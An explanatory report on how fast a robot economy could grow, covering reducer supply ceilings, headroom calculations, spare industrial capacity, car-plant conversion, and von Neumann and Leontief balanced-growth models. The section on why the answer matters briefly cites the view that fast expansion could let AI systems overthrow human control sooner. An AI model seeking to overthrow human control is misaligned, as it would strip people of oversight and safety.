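# Must a Self-Expanding Robot Economy Scale Every Input, or Only the Scarce Ones?

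## What would have to grow for robots to build more robots?

A robot economy is an industrial system in which AI-directed machines do all the work, including making more machines. No such system exists yet. Researchers are interested in it because it would produce its own workforce. Today, a company that doubles its stock of machines must also find people to run them. In a robot economy, factories could build the workers too, so a larger system could add machines faster than a smaller one.

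Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) suggests that a whole set of factories reproducing themselves together is more plausible than a single robot building a copy of itself. Some of these factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. It is unclear how much of industry the set would have to include. The world already makes enormous amounts of steel but rather few precision gears, so fast growth may need only more gears and the few other things in short supply. After enough rounds of growth, though, it may also need more steel and more of everything that goes into steel.

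The question rests on the large assumption that AI can already plan, design, and control machines well enough to mine, weld, assemble and repair. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, judged in August 2026 that AI systems were not close to doing all the cognitive work humans do. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, from Binder's longer technical series, acknowledges that the earlier growth calculations rest on the same assumption. The hardware side has some support. Human operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which Binder takes as evidence that a machine under competent control can do skilled physical work. If AI can do all this work, labor is no longer scarce, and the remaining question is about the physical inputs.

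### One joint, followed upstream

According to Hayakawa (2022), in *Introduction of Technology for Robot Reduction Gear Bearings*, a joint of an industrial robot contains a motor and a precision reduction gear, or reducer. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque (turning force). The reducer trades speed for torque, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid robot has 20 to 40 reducers, according to Denain and Rivière (2026) in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*

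One common design, the strain wave gear, has three main parts. An oval cam with a thin ball bearing around it turns inside a flexible steel cup. At the two ends of the oval, teeth on the outside of the cup mesh with teeth on the inside of a rigid ring. Yu and Gong's *Introducing Kinematic Fundamentals of Strain Wave Gear for Robotic Arm Joint* gives an example with 160 teeth on the cup and 162 on the ring. Each full turn of the cam moves the cup backward by the difference, two teeth out of 160, so the motor must turn 80 times to turn the limb once. Torque rises 80-fold, minus friction losses.

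Commercial strain wave gears use a heat-treated alloy steel. Their bearings, one on the cam and another supporting the output shaft, need unusually pure steel because fatigue cracks tend to start at hard specks of oxide. SKF's *Making quality bearing steel* describes how a Swedish producer melts the raw material, adds chromium, molybdenum and nickel, draws out dissolved gases under vacuum, and stirs the melt with electromagnetic fields from a powerful transformer. Uesugi's *Production of High Carbon Chromium Bearing Steel by Vertical Type Continuous Caster* (1985) reports bringing oxygen down to an average of 5.8 parts per million with a process that includes an electric arc furnace. Making robot joints with these gears therefore depends on chromium mines and electricity.

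Electricity and bearing steel production depend on each other, because power plants need bearings and making the steel for them takes electricity. *Developments in Large Size Round Bloom Rolling Bearing Steels* (2017) describes a project that a Chinese steelworks began in 2006 to improve bearing steels for power generation and wind turbines.

The machines that shape the metal form another loop. Manufacturers cut the cup's outer teeth by hobbing and the ring's inner teeth by power skiving, and Yu and Gong note that both processes require custom tools because the tooth shape is non-standard. The machines used for this are machine tools, as are lathes, milling machines and presses. CECIMO's *Machine Tools*, an introduction from the European industry's association, calls them "mother machines" because they make all other machines, including themselves. UNIDO, the United Nations body for industrial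 development, counts power stations and rolling mills among the things they are meant to make. Machine tools are also full of gears, as Gear Technology's *The Tin Woodman and Mother Machines* points out, so cutting new gears requires existing ones.

Engineers and economists can draw all this as a dependency graph, a network of everything that a product needs, directly or indirectly. Each input is a node, with a line to whatever uses it. The graph for a robot joint has no starting point because it loops back on itself. Tracing it upstream from the reducer leads through steel, furnaces and power plants and eventually back to bearings and gears.

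A loop of this kind shows that one thing depends on another, but not how much. One reducer uses a tiny share of a power plant's output over its lifetime, and the grid could supply the electricity for the next thousand reducers with no noticeable strain. The disagreement is about how long that remains true as the number of robots keeps doubling.

### Scarcity, speed and how to measure them

The binding input is the one whose supply limits overall production at a given moment, so more of any other input would not help. For humanoid robots, Denain and Rivière find that precision reducers come closest. Current world output would equip roughly 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to them. Making more cameras, of which the world already produces about 7 billion a year, would not raise that number. If reducer makers expand quickly enough, another input will become the binding one.

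Spare capacity is the output that existing plants could supply by running longer or by diverting sales from other buyers. American industry, for example, used 76.4% of its capacity in October 2026, according to the official figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Industrial Production Falls 0.4% Despite Factory Gains* (2026). Full use would in theory raise output by about 31%, but some idle capacity is normal, since the Federal Reserve puts average use between 1972 and 2024 at about 79.5%. Diverting sales can free up much more than running longer, because a mill can supply a robot maker without producing more steel if it sells less to a carmaker.

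When spare capacity runs out, producers have to expand, and some can do so much more readily than others. Supply elasticity measures this as the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by 1%. *Estimating the price elasticity of critical mineral supply* (Vertier, Jacolin and colleagues, 2025) studied 318 mines producing eight minerals, including copper and nickel, and found that a 1% price rise lifts a mine's output by about 0.5% over the following five years, which makes supply fairly inelastic. If the same ratio held for very large changes, which nobody has shown, the price would have to quadruple for a mine to double its output.

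Elasticity also depends on how long producers have to respond. VoxEU's *Metals may become the new oil in net-zero emissions scenario* estimates that a 10% price rise increases copper output by 3.5% in the same year and by 7.5% after 20 years. Some new mines take 10 to 20 years to go from discovery to production. Power plants can also be slow to build. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reported in July 2026 that GE Vernova was already taking reservations for turbine deliveries in 2031.

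Economists track how much industries use each other's output with input-output tables, which are official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. In Binder's example, the entry for aluminum smelting lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into the metal, and the entry for aircraft manufacturing shows how much aluminum goes into planes. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. The US government now surveys businesses for the tables every five years, and the most recent detailed set covers 402 industries as of 2017. An input-output table is in effect a dependency graph with amounts attached, but its nodes are whole industries and the amounts are in dollars.

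If a quantity grows continuously at a rate *g* per year, then after *t* years it is e^(*gt*) times its starting size. It has doubled when e^(*gt*) equals 2, which happens when *gt* equals the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. The doubling time is therefore about 0.69/*g* years. At a rate of 0.8 per year, that is about 10 months. The quantity grows by more than 80% over the year because the additions themselves grow in the meantime.

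| Continuous growth rate (per year) | Increase over one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 23 years |
| 0.35 | 42% | 2 years |
| 0.69 | about 100% | 1 year |
| 0.80 | 123% | 10 months |

A doubling time is only informative if we know what is doubling. Denain and Rivière estimate that yearly production of humanoids has recently doubled every 6 months, from a tiny base, reaching about 16,000 in 2025. Production of robotic arms, a mature industry that makes about 570,000 units a year, has taken about 8 years to double. Both doubling times are for yearly production. The number of robots in existence and the output of industry as a whole can each grow at a very different rate for years.

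### Two answers

According to the scarce-inputs view, a robot industry would buy only a small share of the world's supply of most inputs. Its steel orders, for example, would barely add to total demand. Denain and Rivière provide the most careful evidence for this view. They compared world production of each major component with the number that goes into a robot, and found that most were in ample supply. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world produces, and bearings, batteries and wiring look similarly plentiful. Reducers are the main exception, but it should be possible to expand their production too, because they require tolerances in micrometers, rather than the nanometers required for computer chips, and don't need clean rooms.

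On this view, money and effort should go to the few nodes of the graph where supply is both tight and inelastic, since the other inputs can be bought on the market. Robot makers don't need a new copper mine for each batch of robots, for example, because copper is already for sale. A growing robot industry also doesn't need more hospitals or law firms, and *The Economy Is a Graph, Not a Pipeline* builds on that point to argue that parts of an economy can grow without the rest. Denain and Rivière themselves make a more limited claim about what human-run factories could produce within a few years, and they largely set aside the case of robots building robots.

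The argument that every input must scale starts from repeated doubling. Suppose robot production uses a thousandth of the world's output of some part. After ten doublings it would need 1,024 times as much, which is more than the world now makes. If the world made ten times as much of the part, the shortage would come only three or four doublings later. Once the shortage arrives, the plants that make the part must expand as fast as robot production, and so must their suppliers. The same happens for one input after another.

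*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* works from the position that a robot economy must scale every input its machines directly or indirectly depend on. This excludes restaurants and most consumer goods. Steel requires iron ore, coal and electricity; machinery requires steel, electronics and plastics; a factory requires concrete, steel and machinery. Once human labor no longer limits production, growth is limited by how fast this entire stock of physical capital can reproduce itself.

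Forethought gives another reason to distrust calculations that start from the price of a robot. That price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads the cost of buildings and equipment over many years of production. An industry that doubles in a year needs a second factory within that year, so it cannot spread the cost this way. Forethought estimates that if the owner would normally recover the cost over ten years, this part of the robot's cost rises tenfold.

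It is hard to deny that the first robots will come out of existing factories, mines and power plants, or that any surplus will eventually run out. Forethought accepts both points. It expects producers to reallocate existing capital first and build new factories later, when better technology may have made them cheaper. The two views differ on what happens in between: how many doublings the surplus can support, and whether producers can find a way around an input that can't be expanded.

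### Why the answer matters

Small differences in doubling time become very large differences in output. Over six years, output grows 8-fold if it doubles every two years, 64-fold if it doubles every year, and about 4,000-fold if it doubles every six months. Binder estimates that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double roughly every year, assuming the whole system grows together.

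If only scarce inputs have to grow, robots could become common in warehouses, building sites and workshops while the world's steel and electricity output stayed close to current levels. Forecasters could then focus on how quickly the makers of a few components can add production lines. If every input has to grow, the number of robots might still surge at first, but its growth would then slow to the rate at which heavy industry can expand. Forecasters would learn more from a five-year wait for gas turbines than from the price of gears, and the number of robots would be a poor guide to how much the physical economy had changed.

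Forethought argues that a fast expansion could give the country that leads in AI and robotics a decisive economic and military advantage. It could also make AI systems able to overthrow human control sooner, since many ways of doing so depend on new physical infrastructure. The size of a national lead depends on the doubling time. As Binder notes, a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. If doubling takes two years, the same head start means only twice the production.

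## How far can robot production grow on what the world already makes?

The case for expanding only the scarce inputs starts from how little material the robot industry uses. Todd estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that a humanoid weighs about 80 kg and a car about 1,500 kg. The roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 therefore contained about as much material as 850 cars, and the world makes about 90 million cars a year. Humanoid production could grow a thousandfold and still use only about 1% as much material as the car industry.

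A shortage of a single part can still hold up production. If each humanoid needs *a* units of a component and the world makes *S* units a year, that component allows at most *S*/*a* humanoids a year. Production cannot exceed the lowest of these ceilings:

humanoids per year ≤ the smallest of *S*₁/*a*₁, *S*₂/*a*₂, *S*₃/*a*₃, …

The part that limits robot production first will probably come from a small industry, because parts that few other products use haven't been needed in large volumes. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) reports an estimate of 3.8 billion yuan, about $570 million, for China's entire market in strain wave reducers in 2025. Doubling an industry of that size costs far less than doubling the steel industry.

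Todd calculates that a $10,000 robot working around the clock for three years would cost about $0.40 an hour in hardware. If the robot did the work of a person, its maker could probably outbid most other buyers of gears, motors and steel.

### What Epoch AI counted

How far this argument holds depends on the ceilings, which Denain and Rivière estimated in April 2026 for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. They covered humanoids, four-legged robots, robotic arms, wheeled robots (mostly robot vacuums) and drones. They looked at how fast robotics is growing today and how fast other industries grew after a sudden jump in demand. Separately, they worked out what production lines would need, from floor space to gears.

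| Robot type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If the humanoid trend continues to 2031, production will reach about 75 million a year, but Denain and Rivière have little confidence in that number. Most buyers today want humanoids for research or marketing, because the machines can't yet do much useful work. The quadruped trend is more reliable, since customers already use quadrupeds for inspection, security and surveillance.

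Their component ceilings are for a fairly basic humanoid. It has six planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs. It also has four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, and about twelve strain wave gears for tight spaces such as wrists. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, each enough for 500,000 humanoids. It also makes 12 million strain wave gears a year, enough for a million.

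The next ceilings, between 1.25 million and 4.5 million humanoids a year, come from torque sensors, encoders (which measure the angle of a joint), screws that turn rotation into straight-line motion, motion controllers and servo motors. There is little public data on these parts, so Denain and Rivière think the true ceilings are probably higher.

More complex hands would lower the production ceilings. Tesla's current Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if much of the industry adopted similar hands, a humanoid could need three times as many reducers or more. The lowest ceiling would then fall below 170,000 robots a year. But warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require such complex hands, and better software can make up for simple hardware. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with plain grippers.

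### How many doublings a surplus lasts

Headroom is the available supply of an input divided by what robot production uses now. Suppose robots use *U* units of a component a year and the supply is *S*. After *n* doublings of robot production, they use *U* × 2^*n*. The component becomes the binding input when this equals *S*, which happens after

*n* = log₂(*S*/*U*) doublings.

Supply usually grows as well. If use grows continuously at a rate *r* and supply at a rate *s*, then after *t* years use is *U*e^(*rt*) and supply is *S*e^(*st*). The two are equal when e^((*r*−*s*)*t*) = *S*/*U*, or

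*t* = ln(*S*/*U*) / (*r* − *s*) years.

If *s* is at least as large as *r*, the input never binds. Otherwise it always does eventually, however large the headroom.

For planetary and cycloidal reducers, the headroom in 2025 was 500,000/16,000, or about 31, which is five doublings. If humanoid production doubles every six months and reducer output stays flat, humanoid production will use up this headroom in 2.5 years. The table shows the same calculation for the other parts in Denain and Rivière's list.

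| Component | Ceiling, humanoids per year | Headroom over 2025 | Doublings | Years at a six-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 31 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 63 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Torque sensors, encoders | 1.25 million | 78 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 94 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Lead screws, ball screws | 2.5 million | 156 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
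| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 234 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 284 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Cameras | over 1 billion | over 60,000 | about 16 | about 8 |

The ceiling for cameras is at least 2,000 times the ceiling for reducers, but at this pace cameras would run short only five and a half years after reducers. If reducer makers could immediately meet demand, torque sensors and encoders would run short about eight months after reducers would have, and by 19 months every part in the table except cameras would be in short supply. A robot industry can therefore begin by expanding production of one kind of part, as the scarce-inputs view holds, but within two years it would have to expand about ten.

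Other robots use the same parts as humanoids. Denain and Rivière's ceiling of 750,000 quadrupeds implies four planetary reducers in each, so the quadrupeds made in 2025 would have used over three times as many as the humanoids did. If both kinds of robot keep to their recent trends, their combined demand would reach the world's current output of planetary reducers in about 1.9 years, compared with 2.5 years for humanoids alone.

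All these dates rest on the extreme assumption that robot makers buy the world's entire supply. If they bought every reducer, nobody else could make industrial arms, which carmakers and electronics firms depend on and which already help to build other robots. If robot makers can get only a fraction *f* of the supply, production can double log₂(1/*f*) fewer times. With half the world's reducers, humanoid production could double four times before reducers ran short. With a tenth, it could double fewer than two times, and the shortage would arrive in about ten months.

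### How quickly suppliers can raise the ceiling

China produced 44.4% more robot reducers in the first three quarters of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *机器人减速器上市公司持续推进产品研发* (王, 2026), a report in a Chinese securities newspaper. That is a continuous growth rate *s* of about 0.37 per year. If production grew as fast in the rest of the world, the 2025 headroom would last 3.4 years instead of 2.5. After that, humanoid production could grow only as fast as reducer production, doubling every 1.9 years instead of every six months.

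Reducer makers might speed up if robot makers were short of parts and willing to pay. 王 also describes the Chinese company Fulin Precision's plan to spend 250 million yuan, about $37 million, on the first phase of a plant for robot joints. The plant is meant to make about 2 million joints a year, enough for about 90,000 humanoids at 22 joints each, which is more than five times the number produced worldwide in 2025. People's Daily Online's *China's hidden robotics engine* (2026) reports that companies from other industries, including makers of heated towel rails, small-appliance motors and smartphone parts, now sell to robot companies too, though robots often account for less than 1% of their sales.

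Given current expansion plans, Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand for robots suddenly jumped, they think output could plausibly rise 10- to 30-fold.

Assembly plants also take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. Denain and Rivière put the fastest pace in China at 6 to 9 months, though 10 to 12 is more usual. Most Western countries need two years or more for a new plant, but converting an existing one can take 6 to 10 months. If humanoid production doubles every six months, it will at least double while even a fast new plant is under construction, so companies have to start building before assembly capacity runs short.

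To estimate how many plants robot makers would need, Denain and Rivière started from RoboFab, a humanoid factory owned by the American company Agility Robotics. RoboFab makes 150 to 500 robots a year in 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 a year. They assumed that 60% of the target is realistic, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's Texas factory. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

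Past demand shocks give a separate estimate of how fast this growth could happen. For each case in the table, Denain and Rivière compared the factor by which annual production grew in a year, before and after the shock. The last column shows the ratio of the two factors.

| Case | Before, per year | After, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
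| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| World production of small video-piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times from the cases they consider most comparable, excluding rubber at the high end and drones at the low end. Quadruped production now grows about 2.3-fold each year. Multiplying that by the speed-up gives 3.2- to 5.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling time of roughly five to seven months. For arms, wheeled robots and drones, whose production grows more slowly, they estimate doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

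They then imagine that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years of growth at the accelerated rates would bring production to between 10 million and 30 million a year. The upper figure looks too high, because production would have to grow more than fivefold each year to reach it, which is faster than anything in the table. The method applies a ratio from industries that were mostly growing slowly to one that is already growing very fast.

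Their estimates from factories and components are lower, and they are more persuasive because they allow for construction time and reducer supply.

| Yearly production rate by the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

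Humanoids and quadrupeds would again compete for the same gears. Making 5 million humanoids and 8 million quadrupeds a year, the low ends of the plausible ranges, would take about 62 million planetary reducers, or 21 times current output. The high ends would take 40 times current output, which is more than Denain and Rivière think reducer makers could manage even after a demand shock. It would therefore be hard for both kinds of robot to reach the high ends of their ranges at the same time.

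Epoch AI does not appear to have revised the report since April, but newer counts of humanoids are available. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts world shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier. That is still a doubling roughly every six months. Other counts for the same period are higher:

- Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).
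- The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*.
- The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

Even the 2025 baseline is uncertain. Interact Analysis, whose figures appear in *humanoid robot production surged tenfold 2025 commercial deployments remain limited*, counted more than 20,000 humanoids that year, while Denain and Rivière counted 16,000. But if production doubles every six months, even a twofold error in the count moves the date of a shortage by only six months.

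TechNode projects 60,000 humanoids for all of 2026. At that level, headroom in reducers would fall from 31 to about 8 if reducer supply had not grown since 2025, or to about 12 if world supply had grown as fast as China's. Either figure would leave only three or four doublings.

Forecasters expect demand to slow well before production uses them all. TechNode reports a projection of 500,000 humanoids for 2030, and Koetsier reports an IDC projection of more than 750,000. On those projections, humanoid makers would not need all of 2025's reducer output until about 2030, so suppliers would have years to expand. But forecasts have been rising quickly. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 humanoids to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*).

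### Running existing plants harder

Running existing plants longer adds little output. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), an annual revision of the official statistics, puts American industry at 76.8% of capacity in October 2026, against the 76.4% that EconoTimes reported. Manufacturing was at 77.1%. Full use of all industrial capacity would raise output by 30%, which is less than 0.4 of a doubling. If use of an input doubles every six months, it grows by that much in a little over two months. Utilization peaked at 85% in the boom of 1994–95, according to the Federal Reserve, and returning to that level would raise output by only 11%.

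China has more idle capacity, though there is less of it in the industries that matter most for robots. Chinese industry ran at 73.0% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and coal mining at only 61.2%, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Second Quarter of 2026* (2026). *China Industrial Capacity Usage at Over 2-Year Low* (Ferrer, 2026) reports higher rates of 80.1% for general equipment manufacturing, which includes machine tools, bearings and gears, and 78.7% for electronics.

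The American figures also depend on how the Federal Reserve defines capacity. FRED's *Capacity Utilization* describes it as the highest output a plant can sustain on a realistic work schedule, allowing for normal downtime and assuming enough inputs are available. A gear factory might therefore be unable to use its official spare capacity if every gear factory ordered more bearing steel at once. However, a plant that normally works two shifts could exceed its official capacity by adding a third.

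According to *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)*, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a sample of 7,500 manufacturing plants for their actual production, their full production capability and their estimated production in a national emergency. The Federal Reserve sponsors the survey jointly with the Defense Logistics Agency, which handles supplies for the US military.

Emergency capacity is the output a plant could sustain for a year or more with its existing machinery if it added as many shifts as possible, had all the workers and materials it needed, and cost didn't matter. It is much closer than ordinary capacity to what the machines could produce with robot workers, since robots don't need nights or weekends off.

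There are 168 hours in a week, so a plant that now works a single 40-hour shift could run at most 4.2 times as long, which is about two doublings. A plant working 80 hours could gain about one doubling. Steel mills, power stations and chip factories that already run day and night would gain almost nothing. Longer hours would also raise the maximum rate at which industry as a whole can grow.

New capacity is arriving slowly by comparison. The Federal Reserve estimates that American industrial capacity has grown by about 1% a year since 2022, and it expects growth of 1.4% in 2026. Even electric and gas utilities, which are expanding faster, should add only 4.5%. These rates show that little new capacity is already on the way. They are a poor guide to how fast American industry could expand if robot makers placed large orders, because they reflect weak demand as well as physical limits.

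### Converting the car industry

The most ambitious example of diverting existing production is converting car plants to make robots. Todd estimates that the 90 million cars the world makes each year, at 1,500 kg each, weigh 135 billion kg. Todd divides this by 80 kg per robot to get about 1.7 billion robots, then halves that number to allow for losses in conversion. Todd thinks the resulting output of a little under a billion robots a year might be possible within five years if robots could do most physical work.

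Weight is convenient but may be the wrong measure, because a large pressed-steel door is quick to make for its weight, while a robot hand weighs very little and has many small parts to machine, fit and test. Denain and Rivière use floor space instead, and find that car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot per year, almost the same as their estimate of 0.09 for humanoids. On that basis, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure.

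Neither number is reliable. RoboFab has never come near the output that Denain and Rivière assume, but mature robot factories might eventually fit more production into the same space. The lower number is probably the better guide to the first few years. It is still 5,000 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, so floor space for final assembly is unlikely to be the input that limits production.

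The schedule is harder to believe. Todd starts from 10,000 robots a year, and reaching a billion a year in five years would require production to grow tenfold every year. American synthetic rubber, the fastest wartime case in Denain and Rivière's table, grew less than fivefold a year. At that rate, robot production would take about seven and a half years to reach a billion a year. Todd guesses that help from superintelligent AI could make such an expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones, which would be enough to meet the five-year schedule.

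Parts are a bigger problem. A billion humanoids a year is 2,000 times as many as the current supply of reducers allows, and converting an assembly plant doesn't increase that supply. Todd acknowledges that another input, such as a type of sensor, might be the bottleneck, and asks readers with manufacturing experience how feasible the conversion would be.

One reader replied under Todd's post that the factory itself rarely holds up production. Carmakers rely on several tiers of suppliers, and whole regions grow up around a large plant to make its motors, pumps, seats and gauges. A storm or a shortage of memory chips can shut down the plant at the end of the chain. The reader also thinks robots are less like cars than like surgical robots or the vacuum chambers used in chipmaking. Skilled workers still build such machines by hand at around $3 million each, so the reader expects robots to take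 20 years to reach mass production.

The comparison with surgical robots is overstated. The reader has in mind a machine with 240 independently moving joints, while a typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. Humanoids also sold for just under $30,000 on average in the first half of 2026, down from about $37,000 a year earlier, according to the IDC figures in Koetsier. Companies can clearly make them in the thousands without laboratory methods, although most are not yet good enough to replace workers.

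The point about suppliers is stronger. A car company that switched to humanoids would need reducers, torque sensors and encoders in larger quantities than anyone makes today. Some of its existing suppliers could switch too, as the towel-rail and appliance-motor makers in China are doing. But they would then need different tools, materials and parts from their own suppliers, so the conversion would have to spread up the supply chain.

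A conversion on this scale can also happen only once. Todd expects growth to slow once the existing industrial base is in use, because companies would have to build new factories, which could take much longer. If production doubled every year, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years. Once every car plant was making robots, the next doubling would require as much new factory space as the whole car industry has now.

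## Does sustained doubling force every input to grow at the same rate?

Once existing plants are fully in use, robot makers need new factories, and the machines and materials for those must come from other new factories. A theory of this kind of growth that economists developed in the mid-twentieth century implies that some goods can fall far behind while others keep doubling, but goods used to make each other must eventually grow at the same rate.

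### An economy that makes its goods from each other

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), the mathematician John von Neumann described an economy as a list of processes. Each process turns certain amounts of some goods into certain amounts of others over one period. Steel may be used to make machines that make steel, and several processes may make the same good. A machine that survives the period is listed as an input and again, one period older, as an output.

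Von Neumann wanted to know how fast such an economy could expand without changing its structure. Suppose that with one mix of processes, the economy makes 1.8 times as much machinery as it uses and 1.5 times as much power. The next round of production can then be at most 1.5 times as large, because there won't be enough power for more. Moving some machines from machine factories to power plants raises the ratio for power and lowers the ratio for machinery. Each such move lets the economy grow faster, until the two ratios are equal.

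Von Neumann proved that a best mix always exists. There may be several, but they all give the same maximum growth rate. If a best mix produces more of some good than the economy can use, the surplus adds nothing to growth and the good's price falls to zero.

The proof depends on three strong assumptions: doubling every input doubles output, labor and natural resources can expand without limit, and the economy reinvests everything beyond the necessities that workers consume. A human workforce can't double every year, but a robot workforce might, since the economy makes its own robots. The assumption about natural resources remains weak even with robots.

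A closed loop does not guarantee growth. Von Neumann noted that the growth factor can be below 1. In that case the economy uses up goods faster than it makes them, and it shrinks even with the best mix.

### The growth equation

Leontief's version is easier to fill with real numbers, because it needs only one recipe per industry. Leontief (1977), in *Essays in Economics*, separates the inputs that an industry uses up during the year, such as electricity, from those it ties up as capital, such as machines. Whatever the economy makes beyond these two needs is available to households and the government. For the fastest possible growth, nothing is left over for them. If we also ignore depreciation, an economy that grows steadily satisfies

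*x* = *Ax* + *gBx*

- *x* is the list of yearly outputs, with one number for each good.
- *A* is a table of the goods that production uses up. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the amount of good *i* that goes into one unit of good *j*, so *Ax* is everything that production uses up in a year.
- *B* is a table of capital. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the stock of good *i* that producers must hold to make one unit of good *j* per year, so *Bx* is the economy's entire capital stock.
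- *g* is the growth rate per year. If output grows at this rate, capital must too, so *gBx* is the new capital that the economy adds each year.

An invented economy with only two goods shows how this works. Making a unit of machinery uses up 0.2 units of power. Each unit of machinery made per year also ties up 0.8 machines, and each unit of power made per year ties up 2. If *m* is the yearly output of machinery and *p* the yearly output of power, then

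*p* = 0.2*m*

*m* = *g*(0.8*m* + 2*p*)

Substituting 0.2*m* for *p* gives *m* = *g* × 1.2*m*, so *g* = 1/1.2, or 0.83 per year. Machinery output, power output and the stock of machines all double every ten months.

The 1.2 is the number of machines the economy needs for each machine it makes per year: 0.8 in machine factories and 0.4 in the power plants that supply them. These machines take 1.2 years to make another 1.2 machines, which is their payback time. The economy doubles in less time than that because new machines start making more machines right away.

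In Leontief's own model, machines made in one year start work in the next. With that delay, the two-good economy grows by 83% over a year instead of 130%, and doubles in about 14 months.

Kogelschatz's *Bounds and Sensitivity of Growth Rates in an Input Output-Model with Consumption* discusses a formula by the economist Brody for how errors in the two tables affect the growth rate. At 3% growth, an error in *A* matters about 30 times as much as an equal error in *B*. At a rate of 0.83, the formula implies that it matters only 1.2 times as much. This makes very fast growth harder to estimate, because Kogelschatz finds that data for *B* are hardly available, even for Germany.

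### Why connected goods share one growth rate

The equation contains a single *g* because von Neumann and Leontief both looked for growth with fixed proportions. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) points out that the definition uses one growth factor for all goods rather than the best factor for each. So we can't tell from the equation alone whether goods could keep growing at different rates.

Two inputs can't keep growing at different rates if they depend on each other and their recipes are fixed. Suppose machinery output grew at 0.8 a year and power output at 0.5. The amount of power per unit of machinery would fall by about a quarter every year, and any surplus of power would soon be gone. Machinery therefore can't outgrow power for long. Power can't outgrow machinery for long either, because every extra unit of yearly power output ties up two more machines.

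The same argument applies to longer loops, such as the one from gears through steel, electricity, bearings and machine tools back to gears. Once the economy has used up its surpluses, every good in the loop grows at the pace of the slowest.

The Perron–Frobenius theorem applies when input requirements form a table of non-negative numbers and every good depends on every other, directly or through a chain of inputs. In that case, only one mix containing a positive amount of every good can grow while keeping its proportions.

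To use the theorem, we can rewrite the growth equation as *x* = *gWx*, where *W* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*B* and *I* is the identity matrix. Each entry of *W* is the amount of one good that the economy must make, counting indirect inputs, to create the capital for one more unit per year of another. For the two-good economy, *W* is:

| Good the economy must make | For one more machine per year | For one more unit of power per year |
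|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 0.8 | 2 |
| Power | 0.16 | 0.4 |

Creating the capital for a mix of 1 unit of machinery and 0.2 units of power takes 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 units of machinery and 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24 units of power. This is the same mix multiplied by 1.2. No other mix with positive amounts of both goods requires them in its own proportions, so 1/1.2 is the only possible rate of balanced growth.

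The theorem also implies that raising any entry in a connected table raises the multiplier, which lowers the growth rate. So every additional requirement in the loop slows growth, though perhaps only a little.

### Goods that can stay behind

Most economies also make goods that are not part of the loop. The economist Piero Sraffa separated basic goods from non-basic ones in *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities*. Roncaglia (2009) explains in *Basic and Non-Basic Products* that basic goods enter directly or indirectly into every production process. They form a connected core.

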